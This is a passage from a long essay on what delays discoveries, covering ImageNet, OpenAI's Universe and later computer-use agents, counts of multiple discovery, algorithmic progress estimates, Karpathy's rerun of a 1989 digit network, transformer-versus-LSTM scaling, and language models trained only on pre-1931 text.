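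ImageNet is harder to replace. Image search and Mechanical Turk were available to everybody, so another group could have built a similar collection, but Li recalls that people in her field "did not believe in data" at the time. If she had taken her mentor's advice, the demonstration might have come several years later, after somebody else with the same conviction built such a collection. But ImageNet was available for three years before a deep network won its contest. A support vector machine won in 2011, the same year that DanNet beat people at reading traffic signs. For about a year, the data, the chips and the method all existed, but nobody had combined them on this problem.

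Persistence probably mattered most during the winter, because the people who kept working on neural networks trained the students who had the skill to use GPUs and ImageNet when those arrived. Andrej Karpathy, who later worked at OpenAI, says he took up the subject because he happened to be at Toronto, close to Hinton. Knowing whether a delay of this length is normal would require comparing many discoveries.

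### Computer-using agents: an idea tried too early

In December 2016 OpenAI released Universe, a collection of a thousand games, websites and other programs for training AI agents. An agent saw the pixels on a screen and operated a virtual keyboard and mouse, so in principle it could learn any task a person does on a computer. OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) names ImageNet as the inspiration. Li's ImageNet contest had been nearly impossible at first, but error rates had fallen from 28 percent to 3 percent in six years. OpenAI hoped that a hard enough set of tasks would lead to similar progress in general intelligence.

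People at OpenAI were explicit about what they thought was missing. Clark (2016), an employee, argued in the newsletter *Import AI* that strategic competition was coming to center on environments and computation rather than fixed datasets. Sutskever, who had joined by then, told MIT Technology Review that Universe's most important product would be general algorithms that could apply experience from many areas to a new problem.

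The agents learned mainly by *reinforcement learning*. A program tries actions, receives a reward when it succeeds, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever it did before the reward. This works in a game that awards points every few seconds, but on a website the reward often comes only at the end. Suppose that each page has 100 things to click and that booking a flight takes five correct clicks in a row. Random clicking then succeeds about once in 10 billion (100⁵) attempts. At ten seconds per attempt, the program learns nothing until its first reward, which takes about 3,200 years on average, or 160 years with 20 copies running at once.

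OpenAI noticed the problem immediately, writing in its announcement that some browser tasks were too hard to explore by reinforcement learning but that agents could solve them by imitating recordings of people. For *World of Bits* (2017), Shi, Karpathy and colleagues therefore paid crowdworkers to invent and demonstrate web tasks, and trained agents on the demonstrations before letting them practise. The agents completed a range of the tasks but remained far behind people. A later review of the work, *World of Bits* (2022), reports that on flight booking they reached 20 to 30 percent of human performance on requests they had trained on and 16 percent on new ones.

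Karpathy now thinks the project was a mistake. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that it was "way too early", that rewards were too sparse, and that the networks lacked a useful internal representation of the world. Developers had to build language models first and train agents on top of them. A language model trained on text about airports, dates and search buttons doesn't have to learn by chance that the departure city goes in the "From" field. If that training leaves two plausible clicks per page instead of 100, choosing between them at random succeeds once in 32 attempts.

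What happened next supports Karpathy's explanation, though he had the benefit of hindsight. *AgentStudio* (2024) reports that agents trained by reinforcement learning struggled outside the environments they had practised in, and that agents based on language models then gradually solved the simple web environments. OpenAI had plenty of money and talent in 2016, and it had identified a useful goal. The missing prerequisite came from research on predicting text, including the transformer of 2017. The early effort was still of some use, because other researchers went on using its small web tasks as a test.

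By 2026 agents could do most short computer tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), published in June, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5 percent on OSWorld-Verified, a set of desktop tasks that typically take a person about two minutes. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes a similar test for phones as close to saturation for simple tasks in a single app. Only the previous October, in an interview covered by Fortune (2025), Karpathy had listed computer use among the things agents couldn't yet do.

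Longer work was much harder. The new OSWorld test has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must handle an expense claim by reading receipts, tracing an order through email and bank records, responding to a message that arrives halfway through, and asking the user about an inconsistency. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, earning 54.8 percent of the available partial credit, but it fully completed only 20.6 percent of the tasks. Agents forgot constraints, missed new information, guessed when they should have asked, and didn't check their work. Few of Opus 4.8's mistakes involved clicking or typing.

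The test's developers conclude that further progress depends less on larger models or longer runs than on agents that remember the state of a task and catch their own errors. They may be right, but in 2016 OpenAI's researchers also had a reasonable theory of what was missing, and it turned out to be wrong.

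## Counts across many discoveries: independent invention, delays and sudden jumps

A single history can't show whether the 26 years from back-propagation to AlexNet were unusually long, or whether others would have done the work if Hinton and LeCun had given up. Some researchers have therefore collected many discoveries and measured how often several people made the same one, how old the ingredients were, or how large each advance was.

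### Lists of independent discoveries

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that more than one person had made. According to Kelly (2010), they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for parallel cases between 1420 and 1901. Five men claimed to have invented the steamboat, and at least six claimed to have applied electricity to the railway. Given railways and electric motors, Ogburn and Thomas asked, "is not the electric railroad inevitable?" According to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they thought inventions were inevitable once the preconditions were in place and did not depend on any single inventor.

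Merton drew on 264 cases to argue in 1961 that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including those with only one known discoverer. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes this claim and gives his example of Henry Cavendish, many of whose findings remained unknown after his death until others rediscovered them. Merton still thought geniuses speed up science, because one genius does the work of many less talented scientists.

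Evidence against this claim is hard to imagine, since Merton can treat any lone discovery as a multiple that early publication cut short. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes a statement of the hypothesis that describes it as "apparently incorrigible".

Merton (1963) admits in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that historians know who solved a problem, but usually not how many people tried and failed. As a result, nobody knows how many competent scientists it takes to make a solution likely within a given time. He warns that if a funder gave only one grant per problem to avoid duplication, a discovery might become "anything but inevitable".

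These lists also don't show how common multiples are, because their compilers looked only for multiples. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter (2025), who writes about the history of technology, took about 190 important inventions of 1800–1970 from a Wikipedia timeline and then looked for other inventors of each. For 105 (55 percent), he found more than one workable description or serious attempt. For 72 (38 percent), more than one person succeeded or came close. The rates varied little between types of invention, and he saw no clear change over time.

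The difference between 55 and 38 percent shows how much depends on the definition of "the same invention". Julius Lilienfeld patented a kind of transistor in 1926, 22 years before Bell Labs went to patent its own, but he almost certainly couldn't have built a working one with the materials of his time. Potter counts this as a multiple because somebody else also had the idea. For the question of timing, the case is better evidence that the idea came long before the materials it needed. Potter also had to judge whether inventors were independent. He excluded Thomas Hancock's vulcanised rubber because Hancock apparently started from a sample of Charles Goodyear's.

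### What chance alone would produce

Even a high rate of multiples doesn't prove that discoveries are inevitable. Suppose that an average of μ people independently make each possible discovery, and that the number varies between discoveries only by chance. The probability that exactly k people make it is then given by the Poisson distribution:

P(k) = e^(−μ) · μ^k / k!

If μ is 0.9, 41 percent of possible discoveries have no discoverer, 37 percent have one, and 23 percent have two or more. Historians see only the discoveries that someone made, and 38 percent of those have two or more discoverers, the same share that Potter found. His result is therefore compatible with two out of five possible discoveries never having been made.

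That picture is probably too pessimistic. People usually stop working on a problem when they hear that somebody has solved it, so the number of successful inventors understates how many would have succeeded eventually. The Poisson distribution also produces too few large multiples. Potter mentions that seven men in four countries independently discovered stainless steel, but with μ at 0.9, only about one possible discovery in 26,000 should have seven discoverers.

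Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, found the same excess of large multiples in four collections, including Merton's 264 cases and Simonton's 1,434. They conclude that Merton's mathematics was wrong but his claim of inevitability was right. A simpler reading is that discoveries differ greatly in how many people are pursuing them, so some are almost certain to happen soon and others depend on one person.

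Li and colleagues' own collection comes from a database of 40 million articles, and its definition of a multiple is loose. They selected influential papers with a high *disruption index*:

D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ)

Here Nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, Nⱼ the number that cite both, and Nₖ the number that cite only the references. A high score means the paper has displaced the work it built on. They treat two papers that displaced the same older paper as versions of one breakthrough, as when Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each reworked Kurt Gödel's results on the limits of proof. But two papers can start from the same source and discover different things.

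The index also works badly for near-ties. Suppose that 100 later papers cite a breakthrough and none cites anything older, so that D is 1. If the breakthrough cites a rival's simultaneous paper and all 100 later papers cite both, D drops to −1. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) built another measure from 55 million papers. The ten papers on which the two measures disagreed most all belonged to simultaneous breakthroughs, although in some cases the same authors had split one result between two papers. Li and colleagues therefore probably missed some true multiples and included pairs that were only loosely related.

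### Ordinary papers and important problems

Independent discoveries of the same thing are much rarer among ordinary papers and patents than among famous cases. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to measure their frequency without starting from famous cases.

| Sample | What counts as a multiple | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 190 important inventions, 1800–1970 (Potter) | More than one success or near-success | 38% |
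| Protein structures, 1999–2017 (Hill and Stein, in Clancy) | Separate teams working on closely related proteins | 2.9% |
| Current projects of 1,947 academics, 1966 (Hagstrom, in Clancy) | Somebody else publishes first | about 2.5% |
| US patent applications, 1996–2012 (Ganguli and colleagues, in Clancy) | An official dispute over who invented first | 0.02% |

The protein figure is the most reliable, because biologists deposit almost every finished structure in a shared database before they publish. Hill and Stein could therefore see a team's finished work even when another team had published first. Clancy estimated the survey figure from the 1.2 percent of academics who said somebody had already beaten them on their current project, assuming that the average project was half finished.

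If one scientist drops an idea, and somebody else has a constant 2–3 percent chance of publishing it each year, there is a 54–67 percent chance that nobody will publish it within 20 years. At 10 percent a year, the chance that nobody will publish it falls to 12 percent. Clancy chose 10 percent as an illustration for important problems, but there is evidence that such problems attract more people. In Hill and Stein's data, the most popular group of related proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group.

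Clancy concludes that if the discoverer of a major scientific result had missed it, others would probably have found it, but that this is much less true of the details. The ideas most at risk of being missed are those whose importance becomes clear only later, because few people are working on them. Potter thinks this risk may be small, since his list includes some inventions of this kind and still has many that were made independently more than once. He calls that weak evidence, because he did not separate them from inventions that people recognised as important in advance. Back-propagation before 1986 looks like one of the ideas Clancy considers at risk, but several people discovered it anyway.

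Political barriers provide a rough test of how far separate groups reach the same results. During the First World War, scientists' citations of papers from the other side fell by 85 percent, and the two sides' topics became less similar. Soviet and American mathematicians also developed different specialities during the Cold War. When contact resumed, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem he had been unable to solve for 20 years. Nobody he asked in America could help, but Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. The two groups had similar training and many of the same prerequisites, so their choice of topics could evidently delay a result by decades.

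Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) reports that Potter also used the AI model Claude to examine how much sooner a wide range of inventions could have been made, and that most could not have come much earlier. Powered flight, for example, needed an engine with a lot of power for its weight. Such engines appeared around 1880, so an aeroplane was feasible by the late 1880s. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, which the blog describes as only just behind the earliest feasible date.

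That delay is about 15 years, roughly the same as for back-propagation between 1970 and 1986. By this standard, neural networks were hardly late, but 15 years is still long enough to ruin a forecast. The estimates of when each invention became feasible also depend on judgement, including a language model's, and the sample can't include inventions that have been possible for a century but that nobody has made.

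### Published but unnoticed

Merton noted that scientists sometimes publish a finding that nobody notices until somebody else makes it again. *Re-inventing Willis* lists examples from one group of mathematical models. One is the branching process, which describes how a family grows or dies out when each member has a random number of children. Mathematicians described it in the 1840s, and other people rediscovered it at least six times by 1947. In 1955 Herbert Simon published a model in which whatever is already common tends to grow fastest. Physicists found it again in the 1990s, including a 1999 version that came 44 years after Simon's.

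The paper uses a stricter rule than Potter's, counting a rediscovery only when someone reached the same result by the same method. Even so, almost every entry in its table has at least one rediscovery, and most have two. The sample is too narrow to give a general rate of rediscovery, but it shows that results can remain in print for decades without becoming known to researchers in other fields. Better communication could shorten such delays without any new discovery.

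Citation records allow much larger counts. In 2015, Ke and colleagues studied papers that other scientists began to cite only decades after publication. Such a delay can mean that people overlooked a useful result, or that the result was not useful until something else arrived. Citations rise late in both cases, so we can tell them apart only by studying the history of the individual paper.

Sinatra and colleagues reported in 2016 that a scientist's best paper falls at random within the sequence of their papers. If somebody writes 100 papers, the best is as likely to be among the first 20 as the last 20. So nobody can tell from a scientist's place in their career when their best work will come, which is one of the clearest signs of luck in the timing of research. Effort still matters, because a scientist who writes more papers in a year has more chances that year.

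### Old algorithms and new datasets

AI has a well-known count of its own. In 2016, Alexander Wissner-Gross listed six famous advances of the previous decades in Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* and compared the age of the main algorithm with the age of the main dataset. Three of the six are:

| Advance | Age of algorithm | Age of dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition at human level, 1994 | 10 years | 3 years |
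| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 17 years | Same year |
| Near-human recognition of objects in photographs, 2014 | 25 years | 4 years |

The others are IBM's chess computer Deep Blue (whose algorithm was 14 years old and dataset 6), IBM's quiz program Watson (20 and 1) and a Google DeepMind program that learned Atari games (23 and 2). On average, the algorithm was about 18 years old and the dataset less than three. Wissner-Gross suggested that data had been the limiting factor, and that building good datasets might bring breakthroughs much faster than working only on algorithms.

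The dataset was newer in all six cases. If each order were equally likely, this would happen by chance one time in 64, so the difference in age is probably real. It is less clear that the datasets caused the advances. People build a dataset when they think a task is within reach, and a team that is about to succeed often collects data for that purpose, as Google did for translation in the same year. The computers in these projects were probably fairly new too. If computing power doubled every two years, it grew by a factor of about 1,400 between 1994 and 2015, so one could argue in the same way that hardware was the limiting factor.

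The 18-year average is not a typical waiting time either. All six algorithms date from 1983 to 1992, while the advances run from 1994 to 2015, so the later the advance, the older its algorithm tends to be. A different choice of advances could easily have given an average of 10 years or 30. Wissner-Gross also describes five of the six programs as using a "variant" of the old algorithm, without counting whatever their developers had to invent. He traces the 2014 image program to a 1989 network, but the program also came after AlexNet, whose new methods were then only two years old.

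Later events are a fairer test, because he couldn't choose them. He thought that, given the right data, existing algorithms and hardware might be enough for machines to write long compositions and pass standardised exams within a few years. Language models did learn to do both, and they needed enormous collections of text to do it. But they also used the transformer, which nobody had published by 2016. Training compute also grew about 4,000-fold between 2016 and 2022, based on the six-month doubling time that Rahman and Owen found. OpenAI's Universe tested the idea more directly, and it failed.

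The idea remains plausible for particular cases, such as speech and images, where the history of neural networks also suggests that labelled data was scarce. But Wissner-Gross's list contains only successes, so it can't show how often a new dataset leads to nothing. To test the idea in general, someone would need to list every large dataset released in a given period, including forgotten ones, and count how many led to a breakthrough within three years.

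### Large steps, long pauses

The most systematic count in computer science avoids part of this problem because it includes methods that never improved. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Thompson and Sherry (2021) used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace the history of 113 *algorithm families*, which are sets of methods that solve the same problem, such as sorting a list. They counted an improvement only when a new method made the number of steps grow more slowly with the size of the problem, n, in the worst case.

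One of the families, useful in genetics, finds which run of consecutive numbers in a list has the largest sum. Its history spans five years. The times are for a list of a million numbers and a computer that does a billion steps per second.

| Date | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | n³ | 32 years |
| By 1979 | n² | 17 minutes |
| By 1979 | n log n | 0.02 seconds |
| 1982 | n | 0.001 seconds |

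Progress then stopped, because a program has to read every number in the list at least once. Extrapolating the trend in 1982 would have led someone to expect further enormous gains. Anyone who looked only at the next three decades would have thought that algorithms for the problem never improved.

On average, a family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm. Just under half of the families hardly improved, even for large problems. But 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year on average, typically because somebody replaced a method whose steps grew exponentially with one whose steps grew much more slowly. For problems with a million data points, 30 percent of families improved faster than computer hardware, and for a billion data points, 43 percent did.

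Thompson and Sherry checked whether these gains were only theoretical. A method can save steps when n is extremely large but add so much work at smaller sizes that nobody uses it, as happened with the fastest known ways of multiplying matrices. They could count the actual steps for 65 percent of the families, and for most of these the extra work made almost no difference.

An average rate of improvement is a poor guide to when progress on a single problem will come. The typical family improved by 15 percent a year for a million data points. Suppose a problem matches this average over 40 years, but the whole gain comes in one step, which improves performance by a factor of about 270. A smooth forecast with the right average rate would still be wrong in nearly every year. After 20 years, for example, it would predict improvement by a factor of about 16, when the actual improvement would be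 either zero or the full factor of 270.

Discoveries also became less frequent. In the 1970s, researchers improved 34 percent of the algorithm families known by then, and the share fell in later decades. Thompson and Sherry can't say why. Some algorithms were already as good as they could be, the remaining improvements may have been harder to find, and researchers may have turned to approximate methods.

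Those approximate methods include most of modern AI. The count covers only exact algorithms that guarantee an answer, so its percentages don't apply directly to neural networks, which usually don't. AI systems also combine many separate improvements. If a system has 100 parts and each improves in one large step every 40 years, at unrelated times, the system gets two or three large steps a year and its progress can look smooth. The ImageNet contest was closer to a single problem, and its results hardly improved in the year before AlexNet's large step.

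## Experiments that run old methods with modern means

The ImageNet scores don't show which of AlexNet's ingredients were missing in earlier years. Researchers can find out what an old method lacked by rerunning it and adding modern techniques, data or computing power separately.

### The digit network of 1989

In March 2022 Andrej Karpathy rebuilt and retrained the network that LeCun's team trained at Bell Labs in 1989 to read handwritten ZIP codes. It had about 9,760 weights and learned from 7,291 pictures of single digits, each 16 by 16 pixels. The original training took three days on a workstation. Karpathy's copy took about 90 seconds on a laptop, roughly 3,000 times faster, without using the graphics processor.

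The original network misread 102 of 2,007 test digits, and the copy misread 82. Karpathy then added modern techniques, each on top of the previous ones.

| Technique added | Test errors |
|---|---|
| None (copy of the 1989 method) | 82 |
| Outputs treated as probabilities | 87 |
| A modern rule for adjusting the weights | 72 |
| Training pictures shifted by up to one pixel | 43 |
| Dropout, with simpler hidden units | 32 |

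The 1989 network was trained to output 1 for the right digit and −1 for the other nine. Karpathy turned the outputs into probabilities and penalised the network for giving the right digit a low probability. The network then got every training picture right but did slightly worse on new ones. This is *overfitting*, where a network memorises its examples instead of learning what they have in common. The new adjustment rule, AdamW, chooses a separate step size for each weight and discourages large weights. Shifting the pictures gives the network slightly different versions of the same digits, which are harder to memorise. AlexNet also used dropout and the simpler hidden units. The units made little difference here by themselves.

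The techniques in the last two rows account for 40 of the 50 errors that Karpathy removed, and both reduce overfitting. They nearly quadrupled the training time, which would have made training take almost 12 days on the 1989 workstation. Bell Labs could have waited that long, so for this improvement it mainly lacked the knowledge of what to do. But slow computers made that knowledge harder to get, while Karpathy could test an idea in minutes and already knew which ideas were worth trying.

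More data also helped. With about 50,000 training pictures instead of 7,291, the 1989 method made 54 errors, and adding the modern techniques cut that to 24. Karpathy notes that somebody would have had to pay for labelling the extra pictures. The larger set also required more compute. His 100 training passes through it took about 30 times as many steps as the original run, which would have taken three months on the old workstation.

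After that, Karpathy ran out of easy gains. A miniature transformer for images, about the same size as LeCun's network, did worse than the 1989 design. Many other inventions of the intervening 33 years mostly help keep very large networks stable during training, which is not a problem for such a small network. Karpathy concluded that further progress required a larger network, and that a time traveller to 1989 would eventually have needed a bigger computer. The best image networks of 2022 had about a million times as many weights as LeCun's. Karpathy's inference is reasonable, but he did not train a larger network to test it.

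The experiment's main flaw is that it doesn't use the original pictures, which are apparently lost. Karpathy instead shrank pictures from MNIST, a larger collection of handwritten digits, to the old size. He also had to guess some of the original connections and starting weights. His copy therefore made 20 fewer errors than the original before he improved anything, a bigger difference than some of the techniques made. And because he judged each change by its effect on the test digits, the final error count may be slightly too low. These problems can't explain a fall from 82 errors to 32, but a difference as small as 82 against 87 means little. Chameleon's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023) turns the exercise into teaching materials that let students repeat it and try other changes.

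The 1989 network already read about 95 percent of the digits correctly, so Karpathy's experiment shows what limited a method that worked. It is weaker evidence about problems that were then far out of reach, such as recognising the objects in ImageNet.

### Measuring better methods in units of compute

A drop in errors is hard to compare with an increase in computer speed, so AI researchers use the *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which a better method cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. A method that reaches the old result with a tenth of the compute has a gain of 10.

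Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the combined gain from all improvements to language models. Using more than 200 published test results from 2012 to 2023, they found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. Over ten years, that interval covers gains from about 380-fold to about 17 million-fold. Even so, they found that the growth of compute contributed more to performance than better methods did.

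Estimates of this kind are residuals. As *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* explains, researchers usually credit better methods with any improvement that growth in compute doesn't explain, much as economists measure productivity. The total doesn't show which inventions mattered, or whether they would have mattered as much on smaller computers.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain the total gain in algorithmic efficiency through experiments. They calculate that the estimate by Ho and colleagues implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. They began with *ablations* on a small transformer with 3.6 million weights. An ablation replaces one part of a system with an older version to see what that part contributes.

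Most of the inventions helped very little. Changing where the network rescales its internal signals gave a gain of 1.87, and the modern rule for adjusting weights gave 1.67. A newer way of representing word order gave 1.44, and a newer type of hidden unit gave 1.17. The choice of schedule for shrinking the step size during training made a difference of less than 5 percent.

The gains also did not multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four improvements at once, they measured a loss of only 1.33-fold, or 2.7-fold by another reading of the results, whereas multiplying the four separate losses gives 3.55-fold. The researchers suggest that parts of different ages work badly together, so putting one old part into a modern system makes that part look worse than it was.

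Even when the experiments compared the modern transformer with the kind of network that came before it, the gain at this small scale was only 7.9-fold. Adding published estimates for untested improvements, including better text, brought the total to about 76-fold, which left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

### Recurrent networks and transformers

Before the transformer, a standard network for language was the LSTM, short for long short-term memory. An LSTM processes a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary, a list of numbers that it updates after each word. Learned gates control how much of the old summary it keeps and how much of the new word it adds. By word 101, any information the summary still holds about word 1 has gone through 100 updates.

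For each word, a transformer calculates how relevant each earlier word is and combines information from all of them in proportion, an operation called *attention*. It can therefore use word 1 directly when it reaches word 101, rather than depending on a running summary. During training, it can also process all the words of a passage at once, whereas an LSTM has to take them in order.

To see whether the transformer's advantage depends on scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs in many sizes, from 1.6 million weights up to 20.5 million for LSTMs and 29 million for transformers. They measured the *loss*, which is high when a model gives the next piece of text a low probability. No model can bring it to zero, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. They set that unavoidable part at 1.9 and fitted the rest with a curve:

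loss − 1.9 = A · C^(−α)

Here C is compute, and the exponent α determines how quickly the loss falls as compute grows. It was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so ten times the compute reduces the avoidable loss by 19 percent for a transformer and 14 percent for an LSTM. The difference is small, but it recurs with every further factor of ten.

The two curves also give the gain of the transformer over the LSTM:

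gain ∝ C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39

With these exponents, the gain grows about 2.4-fold whenever the transformer's compute grows tenfold. If the exponents were equal, the gain would be the same at every scale. It was 7.9 at an easy standard of performance and 29 at a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it was about 77 at the budgets of 2017.

By contrast, when Gundlach and colleagues removed four important later improvements to the transformer, the exponent stayed almost the same, at 0.089. Those improvements helped by roughly the same small factor at every size the researchers tested.

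They identified one other change whose value grows with scale. Developers with more compute have to decide how much to use for a larger network and how much for more text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended mostly enlarging the network. With ten times the compute, they would have made it 5.4 times as large and used only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about equally, each roughly tripling with ten times the compute, a rule called "Chinchilla" scaling. Later researchers traced the earlier mistake partly to the small size of Kaplan's experiments. The two rules give similar results within the range Kaplan tested and diverge only at larger scales.

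Extrapolated to the compute of 2023, the move from LSTMs to transformers gives a gain of 352, and the better balance between network and text gives 3.7. Everything else that Gundlach and colleagues included gives 2.6. Together these make a total of about 3,360. Because the gains multiply, they measure each share by its logarithm:

log(352 × 3.7) / log(3,360) ≈ 88%

Two changes account for 88 percent of the reconstructed progress. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better text, ways of splitting it into pieces, many small inventions or errors in the extrapolation could explain the difference.

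### How scale can delay a good idea

If somebody had invented the transformer in the early 1990s, two weeks of training on a workstation would have allowed about 12 trillion operations. If the fitted curves held at such a small scale, which nobody has shown, the transformer would have had a gain of about 1.2 over an LSTM. A sensible reviewer could have dismissed it as a minor improvement not worth the trouble of new software.

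The idea would then have become important without any further work on it. Suppose laboratories switch to a new design only when it offers a tenfold gain. Starting from a 1.2-fold gain, they would switch after about four years if their compute quadrupled every year, but after about 16 years if it doubled every two years. Until then, the idea would fail because nobody had enough chips of any kind, rather than because it suited the wrong kind, as in Hooker's hardware lottery. A historian could wrongly attribute the failure to closed minds.

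Small tests are therefore a poor guide to ideas of this type. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some methods might even do worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale. Karpathy's miniature image transformer, which did worse than the 1989 network, may be an example, because large transformers do well on images. A limit on compute would delay the discovery of such methods as well as their use.

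If compute grows steadily, and the value of a single invention grows with compute, then measured progress in methods will look steady even in years when nobody invents anything. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that there may be long periods of minor refinement between inventions like the transformer. Thompson and Sherry found a similar pattern of long pauses and sudden jumps in exact algorithms.

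*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers another explanation for the same results. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing and looked for methods that would use it. If compute had stopped growing, they might have found more methods that make good use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. A lack of compute would then have changed which breakthroughs came, and might have delayed overall progress less than the extrapolation implies.

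### How firm the figures are

The share of 88 percent is more reliable than the total of 3,360. The largest of these training runs used about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations by the usual rule of thumb, and the extrapolation ends at 1.3 × 10²², more than 60,000 times as many. Gundlach and colleagues recalculated the total after changing the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction. When they kept the curves fixed at a point within their measurements, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860, which includes the estimate of 22,000. Under a looser assumption, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. But in all cases, the same two changes accounted for most of the gain.

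The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because developers have spent years learning how to enlarge transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on enlarging LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues note that researchers long thought a simple training rule was much worse for transformers than the modern one, until someone found settings that nearly removed the difference.

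The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their weights for each word. A series of these models trained with increasing compute appears to improve by 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs. Compared with ordinary transformers, the same models show a constant twofold gain, which means no improvement from year to year. A forecaster who extends the first trend might wrongly expect mixtures of experts to bring large gains to developers who already use transformers.

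Other researchers have had trouble checking for scale effects without such experiments. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models by their test scores and assumes that better methods help equally at every scale. It acknowledges that the assumption may be wrong and that testing it would require comparing models from different years at several fixed levels of compute.

Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a small-scale experiment from September 2026 that comes close to this. It combined publicly available training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with text collections from the same years, using up to 10¹⁹ operations per run. The 2019 collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The 2025 collection drew on the whole Web, and its makers had trained a program to pick out the text most likely to improve a model. On simple, mostly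 multiple-choice questions, better text gave a 12-fold gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. The newest text and recipe together gave only about a 15-fold gain, well below the 44-fold gain expected from multiplying the two.

Data may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from poor text as well as good. The article also argues that better recipes were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, by keeping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. A compute-equivalent gain measured on a small model can't capture that, just as Karpathy's small network couldn't benefit from techniques for stabilising large ones. But the result suggests that part of what Ho and colleagues measured came from work on data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* makes the same case and says data quality might even account for most of it.

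### Models that have read nothing after a certain year

All these experiments start from ideas already known to be good. A newer kind tests whether a discovery was within reach before anybody made it. Researchers train a language model only on text from before a chosen year and see whether it can produce something discovered later. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. If it could, that would be evidence of conceptual readiness, since the necessary ideas would already have been in print.

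Asking an ordinary model to pretend that it is 1911 doesn't work, because its training data includes the answer. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a modern model pairs of rival explanations, such as Einstein's relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the ether, and asked which one reinterpreted the facts. The model relied on its memory of history rather than judging the theories. It chose correctly in 87 percent of 60 trials when it saw the real names, but in only 48 percent, no better than guessing, when the names were disguised. Even then it always got relativity right, because it could recognise the formula.

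In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model trained from scratch on English text from before 1931. It has 13 billion weights and learned from 260 billion word fragments in books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases. They propose to test it on later inventions, including Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation and Chester Carlson's 1942 patent for photocopying. They had not yet run that test when they announced the model in April 2026.

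Their closest result so far is about programming. They showed models with the same cut-off a few short programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked for new ones. The models did far worse than similar models trained on the Web, but their performance improved slowly with scale. All their correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. One model was given a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. That shows some ability to go beyond the training data, but the example already contained most of the answer.

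Later knowledge can leak into the training text, which is a bigger problem for any test of discovery. Libraries misdate documents, and publishers add modern introductions to old books. Levine and colleagues filtered their collection for anachronisms, but information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War still got into the model. They also used current AI models to turn the model into a chatbot, which can introduce modern habits of thought. If a model like this described a helicopter or a photocopier, nobody could be sure that its training text hadn't mentioned one.

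*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) uses 2,344 historical events to check whether information from after the cut-off leaked into the model. One test measures how improbable a description of each event is under the model, which should rise for events after the cut-off. In another, the model answers questions about the events. A correct answer about a later event suggests a leak, but a wrong answer is evidence against one only if the model can answer similar questions about earlier events, because a model that had learned no history would also get the later ones wrong.

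Failure would be hard to interpret too. Scanning software makes many mistakes in the old text these models learn from. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on uncorrected scans learned only 30 percent as efficiently as one trained on text that people had typed out, or about 70 percent after a simple automatic clean-up. They estimate that enough historical text exists to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model might fail to find general relativity because it was too weak, so researchers could not infer from its failure whether physicists in 1911 were ready.

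*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) mentions a model called Machina Mirabilis as a recent attempt at Hassabis's test. It suggests giving the model the observations available before relativity, together with conditions that a theory must satisfy. But whoever chooses them today knows which ones led to the answer, as Simon did with Planck's problem. The article also suggests having AI systems discover the hidden laws of invented worlds. This avoids leaks, because a model can't have read about those laws, but success there wouldn't show when a real discovery became possible. A model that makes thousands of attempts may also produce the right theory among many wrong ones. Physicists in 1911 would have had to work out which one to believe, though readers today would recognise it.

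## Economic measurements: how much progress extra research effort buys

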